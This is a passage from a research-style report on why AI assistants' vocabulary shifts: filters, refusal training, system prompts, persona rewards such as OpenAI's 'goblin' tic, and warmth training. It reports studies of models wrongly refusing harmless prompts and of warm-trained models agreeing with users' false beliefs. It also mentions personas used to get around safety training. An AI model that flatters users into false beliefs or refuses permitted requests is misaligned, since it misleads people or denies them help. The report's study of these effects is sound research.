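OpenAI has explained why it removed the phrases, but not where they came from. Training on how to respond to distressed users is a plausible source. The October sample reply to the user who feared aircraft includes slow breathing and assures the user that their experience doesn't mean they are "crazy". "Take a breath" and "you're not broken" closely resemble this wording, but they appeared in replies to people who had shown no such fear.

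If the distress training caused this, the phrases were a side effect that OpenAI hadn't asked for. Its rule on supportive language covers mental health topics, and a question about dating in San Francisco isn't obviously one of them. The rule also bars models from pretending to know what a user is going through. But similar wording is weak evidence of a shared source, because phrases of comfort are common in ordinary writing and OpenAI made several other changes around the same time.

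One of these was routing. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test in which the system could switch models for a single message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user might therefore see one unusually therapeutic reply mid-chat, even if they had not changed their chosen model. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI also changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default personality more conversational.

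These explanations predict different dates and places for the reassuring phrases:

| Possible cause | When the phrases should become more common | Where they should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Distress training | With the GPT-5 Instant update of 3 October 2025 | Mostly in answers to questions that mention a setback or disappointment |
| Routing | From September 2025, when testing began | Only in messages that the system sent to another model |
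| New personality instructions | On 22 January 2026 | In ChatGPT, but not in tests of the same model without those instructions |
| Later general training for warmth | With a later model, such as GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 | Across many topics, including neutral ones |

An investigator could test these explanations with three sets of questions. One would describe real distress, one would mention an ordinary disappointment, such as a failed date or a rejected job application, and one would be neutral, such as how to read a lease. If unneeded reassurance rose with the October update in answers about disappointments, say from 2% to 9%, but stayed near zero for neutral questions, that would support the distress training as the cause. If it rose equally for neutral questions, a general change in style would be more likely. If it first rose in January, the October training could not explain it alone, though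 the new instructions might have amplified a tendency that the training had created.

Outsiders would now find this test difficult to run. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and it scheduled GPT-5.2 Instant for retirement on 3 June. Developers may still have access to these models, but tests run that way could lack ChatGPT's personality instructions and routing. Answers that people saved at the time would reflect both, but they would need to come with the date and the full question. Posts collected from Reddit, like the reports of swearing, would not be a fair sample.

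OpenAI could also search its training material for the phrase. If the clinicians' ideal responses often included the assurance that a person is not broken, and OpenAI used those responses as training examples, the model may have learned the phrase from them. If the phrase were absent from them, the model might still have learned a general habit of reassurance, or the phrase might have come from a later stage of training. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the model that differ only in whether they were given the distress examples, then ask both the same ordinary questions. If only the copy trained on those examples reassured people who had expressed no worry, the examples would be the cause.

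OpenAI has checked for effects of this kind at least once, when it later gave ChatGPT short safety summaries to help it recognise risks that emerge over time. It compared everyday answers with and without the summaries and found that they were broadly similar and that users had no meaningful preference between them. This result doesn't apply to the October training. A preference test can also miss a change in vocabulary, since users might like two answers equally even if only one told them to take a breath. Counting reassuring phrases in the same pairs of answers would detect the difference.

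## How safety filters change the words users see

Developers can enforce a rule such as OpenAI's ban on erotica by removing text from the training data, training the model to decline, blocking a user's request, or blocking a finished answer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, distinguishes filters in a running product from "offline" filters on training data. A developer might use a small, fast filter in the product and a slower, more accurate one offline.

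| Where the developer acts | What happens | Expected effect on the words users see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Pages disappear before the model can learn from them | The next base model may use fewer of those pages' words, including harmless ones |
| Requests | A notice appears and the model writes nothing | The notice replaces every word the answer would have contained |
| Answers | A notice replaces the model's draft | Words that often lead to blocking become rarer, and the notice adds its own |
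| The model's own training | The model declines or answers in part | The new wording varies with the question |

### A word list that removed legal and medical pages

The best-documented case of overblocking involves C4, a collection of web pages that Raffel and colleagues described in 2020 and that developers used to train early language models such as T5. Raffel and colleagues started from a copy of the web made in April 2019 and deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

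In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the web-text corpus C4 with a version made without its word-list filter, which deletes pages containing listed words. The filter had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

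Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 pages deleted by the filter into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics, and the deleted pages included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage. The filter's word list contains "sex", so it would have deleted a page explaining the law on sex discrimination. The filter removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English, compared with 6% of those labelled White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advised against filtering web text with word lists.

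These deletions made legal words rarer in C4 only if legal pages were a larger share of the deleted text than of the rest, which Dodge and colleagues don't report. They also didn't train a model on each version and compare the models' answers.

Some later projects use a word list only as a first step. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. Their list flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then selected which of these to remove. In the last phase of pretraining, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents in the training data.

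Other developers have found ways to avoid deleting a page for one word. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. Its developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model that runs on phones, describes filtering pages by their proportion of profane words, which keeps pages with only an isolated one. *DETER* (2026) discusses removing only the unwanted passages from a document. However, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) still lists C4's older rule against documents with toxic words among its filters.

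Classifiers make mistakes too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied several filters to recent web pages. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% for either group, but two of them removed sentences about women three to four times as often as sentences about men. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, notes that a classifier that consistently mistakes a slang term for abuse can keep the term out of the training text altogether.

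Filtering training text with classifiers instead of word lists could, in principle, make both legal and sexual words more common without anyone intending it. Pages on sex discrimination or contraception would return to the training text, and the next base model might use more of their vocabulary. No known study shows this happening in an assistant, and later training could hide the effect. Outsiders would also have trouble telling when the change happened, because some developers don't describe their filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports, the developers of ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention how they filtered harmful text.

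### What blocking does to a word count

A filter on answers changes word counts even if the model writes exactly as before. Let p be the share of drafts that contain a certain word, r_w the share of those drafts that the filter blocks, and r the share of all drafts that it blocks. Out of N drafts, N × (1 − r) pass the filter, and N × p × (1 − r_w) both pass and contain the word. Dividing the second number by the first gives the word's prevalence among the answers that pass:

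p′ = p(1 − r_w) / (1 − r)

Suppose 2% of drafts contain an explicit sexual word, and the filter blocks 90% of these and 1% of the rest. For 10,000 drafts, the result would be:

| | Drafts | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explicit word | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Without one | 9,800 | 98 | 9,702 |
| Total | 10,000 | 278 | 9,722 |

The filter replaces 2.8% of all answers. The prevalence of explicit words falls from 2% to about 0.2% among the answers that pass. More than a third of the drafts the filter blocks contain no explicit word.

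If every replacement notice and 1% of the answers that pass the filter contained the word "policy", it would appear in all 278 notices and about 97 of the passed answers. Its prevalence on users' screens would then be 3.75%, compared with 1% without the notices. The filter would therefore make institutional words more common as well as making sexual words rarer.

The wording of the notice can reverse the result for sexual vocabulary. If each notice mentions "sexual content" and the investigator's list includes "sexual", 298 of the 10,000 answers on screen contain a listed word, which is about 3%, compared with the original 2%.

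Blocking can also make legal words rarer if they often appear near sexual ones. If 1% of drafts contain "consent" and the filter blocks 30% of those drafts, about 0.7% of the answers that pass the filter contain the word.

Under this formula, blocking can raise a word's prevalence by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r). In this example, the prevalence of "lease" would rise by about 3% of its original value if the filter never blocked a draft containing the word. For blocking alone to raise legal vocabulary from 10% to 16% of passed answers, the filter would have to block at least 37.5% of all drafts. A large rise in legal or institutional words is therefore more likely to come from the notices or from a change in what the model writes.

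The same arithmetic works for a filter on requests if p describes the answers the model would have given. Outsiders can't see those answers, but a developer could generate them privately and count their words. The calculation assumes that users' behaviour stays the same, but someone who receives a notice may ask again and receive another, which would add uses of "policy".

### From refusals to partial answers

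A model trained to decline requests writes its own refusals. A typical refusal used to be a single sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which contains no legal or institutional words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which is based on whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse.

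The model learns to answer harmless requests in full. If a full answer could help someone cause harm, the model gives general guidance without the dangerous details. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

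reward = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If the refusal also suggests a useful alternative, its helpfulness score and reward might both rise to 0.6. The training therefore favours explanations and suggestions, which can introduce legal and institutional words, over one-sentence refusals.

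In one of OpenAI's published examples, legal and institutional words replaced technical ones. A user asked for technical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The older model o3 supplied them. GPT-5 declined to give the details and told the user to follow "standards & law", comply with fire regulations and work under a licensed pyrotechnician. Yuan and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method and did not count words, so it can't show how common such language is.

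If GPT-5 uses more legal words in these answers, the increase is at least partly intentional. Yuan and colleagues list "lawful/ethical guidance" among the kinds of help their method rewards, but don't mention a target for any particular word.

They also compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. For requests with harmful intent, the average helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3, so many refusals must have gained advice or suggestions. Counting the legal words in both models' answers would show how many the new training added.

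The effect on ChatGPT's answers overall also depends on how often people make such requests. If 2% of requests received the new kind of reply, and half of those replies contained a legal word that the old ones lacked, the share of answers containing legal words would rise by one percentage point. Other developers' assistants could change in similar ways, since *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

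A word count should exclude the reasoning that some models write before answering. In one published example, o3's reasoning includes "Under policy we must refuse", but the answer doesn't mention a policy.

### Separating notices from the model's words

Filter notices often repeat word for word, so an investigator can start by grouping identical answers. Developers can also train a model to give one fixed refusal, so repetition doesn't prove that a filter was involved. With the developer's logs, an investigator could tell which of the two produced the answer, and some programming interfaces also indicate when the platform has blocked a reply.

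Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, classified platform-blocked replies as refusals. This works for measuring how often users get no answer, but a study of vocabulary should report blocked replies separately. If a blocked reply is empty, counting it lowers the measured prevalence of every word. In the earlier example, the investigator would report that "policy" appeared in 1% of the model's own answers and 3.75% of everything on screen.

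Comparing products with different documented filters is a less precise test because their models and system prompts usually differ too. The comparison is more informative if two products use the same model but only one has an answer filter. A better test is to save an open model's drafts and pass them through a filter such as Llama Guard, which *A Different Approach to AI Safety* suggests for use in products. Because the drafts stay fixed, this test gives r_w for each word and r for the whole set. The result applies only to that filter and those drafts, and a commercial assistant may use a different filter.

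### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) measures how often a system refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. It has 250 harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the contrast tests whether a system recognises the user's intent or reacts to keywords.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested seven recent models without a system prompt, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found that they fully refused between 1% and 11% of the harmless prompts. Telling some of the models that they were tax accountants raised the rate modestly. The test had only 250 questions, so a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points.

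*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) used a newer test with 340 harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Refusals were rare for most types of prompt but very common for a few, including harmless role-play, so an average can hide a problem that affects only certain users.

These rates suggest that mistaken refusals have little effect on how often words appear across all answers. If 2% of ordinary requests resembled the prompts in XSTest, and an assistant refused 11% of those requests, 0.22% of its answers would be mistaken refusals. Even if all of them contained "policy", they could not explain a rise of several percentage points in the share of answers containing the word.

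Changes in how models phrase refusals can also distort the measured refusal rate. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) got different rates for the same responses from a search for standard refusal openings and a classifier that read each answer. A search for standard openings misses refusals that begin with an explanation, just as a search for medical disclaimers misses advice to see a doctor. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) avoids this problem with a classifier that counts polite explanations and redirections as refusals. By this measure, a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 9.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 76.0% of its unsafe ones.

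A system can refuse often and still be poor at recognising danger. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research questions, reports both refusal rates and Youden's J, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J near zero, which means it refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J.

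XSTest's method could also show which words trigger a notice, although it wasn't designed to study vocabulary. An investigator could ask "What does the law count as harassment at work?" and then repeat the question with "sexual harassment". If only the second version produced a stock notice about policy, the added word would be the likely trigger. Testing many such pairs, each several times, would show how often this happens and how many institutional words the notices add.

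### Do filters make assistants use euphemisms?

Filtering could make euphemisms more common in two ways. A filter might block mildly worded drafts less often than other drafts, or a developer might train the model to avoid answers that the filter blocks.

A filter can greatly change the wording users see just by blocking some drafts. Suppose a model writes 100 love scenes in explicit language and 100 in euphemisms, and the filter blocks 90 of the explicit scenes and 10 of the euphemistic ones. Euphemistic scenes then rise from 50% of the drafts to 90% of the scenes users see. The model's writing has not changed, and users see fewer euphemistic scenes than they would without the filter, but a reader might think the model had started to use more euphemisms.

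There is good evidence that at least one assistant softened offensive language without being asked to. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs, obscenities and other sensitive expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times and gave no instruction about tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests.

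Ten linguists rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Only 15.6% of the sentences they considered taboo were still taboo after paraphrasing, while 51.6% had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite.

A statistical test found clearly more moves towards milder language than towards offensive language, whereas random disagreement in the ratings would produce about as many of each. Inconsistent ratings could still explain some of the change, because taboo is the highest category and a sentence that one reader rates as taboo can only stay there or move down.

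Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to the training that makes models avoid harmful language, but they didn't test a version without that training. They also didn't ask people to paraphrase the same sentences, and people might have softened them too. They tested a single model from 2024 through OpenAI's API and didn't isolate the effect of any filter. The study is therefore much better evidence that an assistant softened its language than that filtering was the cause.

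Softer language can be clinical rather than euphemistic. In one example, GPT-4o-mini replaced a coarse phrase with "oral sex", which is just as clear. If an investigator's word list contained "sex" but not the coarse phrase, the count of sexual words would rise even though the sentence had become less offensive. The list would need separate entries for coarse, clinical and euphemistic terms.

To test whether a filter only selects milder drafts or the model has learned to avoid explicit words, a developer could switch the filter off and compare the model's drafts from before and after training on the filter's decisions. The later drafts should contain more euphemisms only if the model has learned to avoid explicit words.

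## How system prompts and persona training change wording

Outsiders can rarely switch off a company's safety filter, but they can often leave out its system prompt, because developers sell API access that lets customers write their own instructions or send none. An investigator can therefore ask a model the same questions with the full prompt, with one sentence of the prompt removed, and with no prompt.

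### Removing a sentence

Anthropic publishes a version of the prompt it uses for each Claude model in its apps. The text in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to note, in answers to legal or financial questions, that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor. Suppose an investigator asks the model 1,000 questions about leases under each condition and searches for "not a lawyer" and its variants:

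| Instructions | Answers with the disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 80% |
| Prompt without that sentence | 22% |
| No prompt | 30% |

The sentence would add 58 percentage points, and the rest of the prompt would subtract eight, perhaps because Anthropic also asks for brief disclaimers. Comparing the full prompt with no prompt would show only the net difference of 50 points.

Removing a sentence from a system prompt may change nothing if another sentence has the same effect. Anthropic asks Claude for a warm tone in one sentence and for kindness and empathy in the next. Suppose 12% of answers contained a comforting phrase when one or both sentences were present, and 4% when neither was. Removing them one at a time would make both look irrelevant, so the investigator also has to remove them together or add each one alone to an empty prompt.

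Prompts can also supply words through their examples. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample reply that declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, sent the model the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. He wondered whether the example would make the model slightly more likely to mention axolotls in general. Deleting the example and counting axolotls in answers to unrelated requests would show whether it does.

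An outsider can only remove sentences from a system prompt that the developer has published. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published text is one version, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to the published prompt don't apply to the API. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentions, the model described further blocks of instructions on tools, memory and search. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

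The app may not use the model the investigator selected. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a safeguard redirects some Fable queries to Opus 5, on average in under 5% of sessions.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai system prompt than through the API without one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave some worse answers than earlier models to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic says that changes to the prompt largely fixed this. These results don't include word counts, but they mean that a prompt change could alter the wording app users see in a crisis without changing the same model's answers through the API.

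The investigator has to repeat the test for each new model, because a prompt sentence that hardly affected one model's vocabulary might strongly affect the next model's. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic employee Tariq Shihipar as saying that the newest models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them.

### What the published prompts ask for

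Some instructions in a prompt specify a register directly. Others describe a character or a layout, and the model has to infer how to write. Anthropic directly requests a warm tone, though without specifying particular words. It also tells the model to avoid formatting in friendly or emotional chats, on the grounds that formatting makes a conversation feel more formal. That instruction covers only layout, but the reason given implies that the prose should be informal too.

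In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) argues that an earlier layout instruction indirectly affected the model's prose. Anthropic had discouraged bullet points in Fable 5 without giving a reason, and Breunig thinks the model kept writing short, curt points but packed them into dense paragraphs. This is one reader's impression, which could be tested by comparing answers with and without the instruction.

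The sentence about lawyers is a stronger instruction on legal vocabulary than anything in the usage policies, because it specifies what Claude should say. It was still in the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026. Fable 5.1's prompt also includes an instruction to answer concisely, which could raise the rate of "lawyer" per million words without changing its prevalence.

In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic forbids the model to name a mental health condition that the user hasn't mentioned, which should make words such as "depression" rarer. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic lets Claude suggest a licensed doctor or psychiatrist who could make a diagnosis. The answer to a message about feeling low might therefore include the word "licensed" from Opus 5 but not from Fable 5.1.

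Anthropic also removed a paragraph from the system prompt when it moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The paragraph had instructed Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out, never to ask them to keep talking, and to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. Without it, phrases such as "thank you for reaching out" might become more common. Breunig suggests that the paragraph may have ended conversations too abruptly or reduced use of the product, but Anthropic hasn't published its reason. Testing Fable 5.1 with and without the paragraph would isolate the effect of the deletion, which a comparison with Fable 5 wouldn't do because the model changed too.

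In the same update, Anthropic told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls this a "hot fix" for a habit that was either hard to train out or noticed too late. If "honestly" returned after an investigator deleted the ban, the prompt had only been suppressing the habit.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also publishes prompts, but the published history has not always been complete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a sentence telling it not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this sentence was missing from the published history. An investigator working from that history would have had no chance to test it.

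404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of the chatbot's personas, including a therapist and Ani, a romantic companion. The prompt for a conspiracy theorist contains an explicit instruction to use a "wild voice". It also describes the character as spending a lot of time on the forum 4chan, which only implies a way of talking.

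A copy of Ani's system prompt, of unconfirmed origin and circulating as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes the character as a "girly, cute" 22-year-old who likes easy-going flirting. If the copy is genuine, those lines imply affectionate language but don't ask for any particular endearment, so "sweetheart" in Ani's replies would come from the model's interpretation of the character.

| Instruction | Prompt | How it affects register | Words to look for |
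|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor | Fable 5.1, Opus 5 | Asks for a specific statement | "not a lawyer" |
| Use a warm tone | Fable 5.1, Opus 5 | Asks for a register | Comfort and encouragement |
| Avoid formatting in emotional chats | Fable 5.1 | Implies informality | Fewer official phrases |
| Optionally explain that claude.ai doesn't permit work on malicious code | Fable 5.1, Opus 5 | Allows an institutional statement | "isn't permitted" |
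| Speak in a wild voice | Grok's conspiracy theorist | Asks for a register | Exaggeration |
| Like easy-going flirting | Ani, unverified copy | Implies affection | Endearments |

### OpenAI's goblins

A persona can also affect answers that never received its instructions. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. It didn't publish the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare.

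OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase, and a second analysis traced much of it to "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy prompt described a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI quotes don't mention creatures.

The Nerdy persona accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. This ratio doesn't prove that the persona was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

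During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task and a reward scores them. OpenAI next compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets.

That percentage doesn't show how large the preference was or how many datasets OpenAI checked. The smallest number of datasets that could produce it is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creatures only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the reward may have favoured playful answers, which happened to contain more goblins. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring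 them again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the personality training to the model's other answers.

OpenAI attributes the spread of the tic to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then uses it more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, so a count of the original two words would have missed part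 of the habit. Counting every animal would have exaggerated it, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with Nerdy. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction against it.

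OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the lines mentioning goblins, which gives anyone a ready-made removal test.

The account doesn't explain where the habit began, or why the reward scored the creatures highly, except that they fit a playful style. A reward can only reinforce a word that the model already writes sometimes, and OpenAI says that the creatures may have appeared before GPT-5.1. OpenAI did the audit itself, and outsiders don't have the training data or the scores. It reports no experiment in which it retrained the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test of the reward's effect.

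Even so, the concentration in one persona, the scores for the same tasks and the parallel rise without the prompt support OpenAI's explanation that the goblins were a side effect of rewarding a deliberately playful style. Rewarding an affectionate or official-sounding persona could in principle spread endearments or talk of "policy" in the same way, but this case is evidence only about creature words.

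### How a conversation changes the persona

What the user writes can also move a model away from its usual manner. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes, while the models played 275 roles such as consultant, bard and ghost. They then took the difference between the average activations for the ordinary assistant and for the roles, and used it as a scale they call the Assistant Axis.

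They then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, without a system prompt and with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed near their default persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in replies' positions on the axis, but it predicted little of the change from one reply to the next.

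| Keeps the model near its default | Moves the model away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Emotional disclosures |
| Technical questions | Demands to say what being an AI feels like |
| Editing requests | Requests for a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |

A tenant who asked for a list of documents would probably keep a model near its default, while one who described how frightening the eviction had been might not. If more users described their fear like this, the assistant's wording could change without any new prompt or training. However, Lu and colleagues measured activations, not vocabulary, and used simulated users. The language changed most clearly when they artificially pushed the activations far from the default, which often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

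They also held the persona in place by preventing the activations from moving too far along the axis. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on ability tests. The same method could test whether movement along the axis affects vocabulary. If an emotional conversation produced fewer therapeutic words with the limit than without it, that movement would be part of the cause.

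Instructed personas have the opposite problem, because the model returns to its default. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the boastful Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers inserted the same test questions at ten points to see how the answers changed.

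The characters' style faded in both kinds of conversation, but faster when the user wanted ordinary help. At the start, words such as "magnificent" distinguished Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers as Gaston, and phrases such as "As an AI" distinguished its answers without a persona. Over the conversations, the characters' patterns became rarer and the default ones more common. By the end, a program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one. The conversations fitted well within the models' memory limits, so the instructions had not dropped out.

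The final question was the same each time, so the earlier conversation must have affected the answer, even though Lu and colleagues found that the latest message matters a great deal. A researcher who tests a persona only on its first answer may overestimate its effect on vocabulary in long chats.

At first, models with a persona answered more of XSTest's unsafe questions than models without one, but refused more of its harmless ones. Refusals of unsafe questions then rose towards the default level, while refusals of harmless questions rose only in the interview conversations. In one example, Gemma 3 27B in character initially answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds. If such refusals mention rules or policies, a persona's institutional vocabulary could grow over a conversation even as the persona's characteristic words become less frequent.

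These results come from fictional characters and scripted users, in conversations longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection of real chats. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that larger models kept their personas better, though the personas still faded. A commercial companion with a long, detailed prompt might stay in character longer.

### Training a model to be warm

Developers can train a model to use a particular style instead of describing that style in a prompt. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, and measured what else changed. For training data, they rewrote the AI replies in real conversations to be warmer, trying to keep the content the same. The new replies had more empathy, validation, informal language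 and pronouns such as "we". The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports 3,667 pairs of messages in the training set.

The researchers measured warmth with a small language model, which estimated how much more likely each answer was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". The scores rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

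On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't describe the average effect on plain questions.

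To check whether any further training would do the same, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but most of the error gap remained after adjusting for length. On a separate test, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

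The warmer wording was intended, since the training examples contained it. The additional agreement with false beliefs was a side effect, and it could add phrases such as "You're right". Ibrahim and colleagues didn't count endearments or therapeutic words separately, so their results can't be used to tell which kinds of intimate vocabulary became more common. They also didn't test whether a persona trained under one prompt spreads to answers given without that prompt, because they trained the model to be warm in every answer.

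The researchers also gave two of the original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt. Errors rose here too, but by less and not on every task. So instructions and training can produce similar behaviour, and a reader can't tell from a warm answer alone which of them caused it.

### Telling an instruction from a trained habit

An instructed persona should disappear when the investigator deletes the instruction and starts a new conversation. The new conversation is needed because earlier replies in the persona's style could keep it going. A habit that training has spread should remain without the instruction but change when the developer releases a new model.

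Testing two models with and without the same instruction can show both effects. Suppose the figures below are the share of answers that contain an endearment:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the persona instruction | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| With the persona instruction | 5% | 15% |

The persona instruction makes endearments 25 times as common in both models. It didn't change between them, so it can't explain why endearments tripled in the new model. They also tripled without the instruction, which is the pattern OpenAI found with goblins. If the rate without the instruction had stayed at 0.2%, the new model would have become more responsive to the persona, but the habit would not have spread beyond it.

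A third possibility is that the developer rewrote the persona's prompt when it released the new model. Giving the new prompt to the old model would test this explanation. If the old model's endearments also rose to 15%, the new prompt would be enough to explain the increase.

This test still can't show that persona training caused a habit that remains without the instruction. The new model might have learned endearments from different pretraining text or from users' ratings. OpenAI needed its own reward scores to link the mentions of goblins to the Nerdy persona. If the developer has no such records, it would have to retrain the model without the persona reward and repeat the test.

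## How preference training raises words nobody asked for

The reward behind OpenAI's goblins favoured a style that someone had chosen. Most preference training starts from a more general judgement about which of two answers is better. Any word more common in the preferred answers can then spread, even if it had nothing to do with the rating. If raters liked thorough answers about leases, and those answers happened to mention "compliance", the word could become more common without anyone asking for it.

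### Comparing a model before and after training

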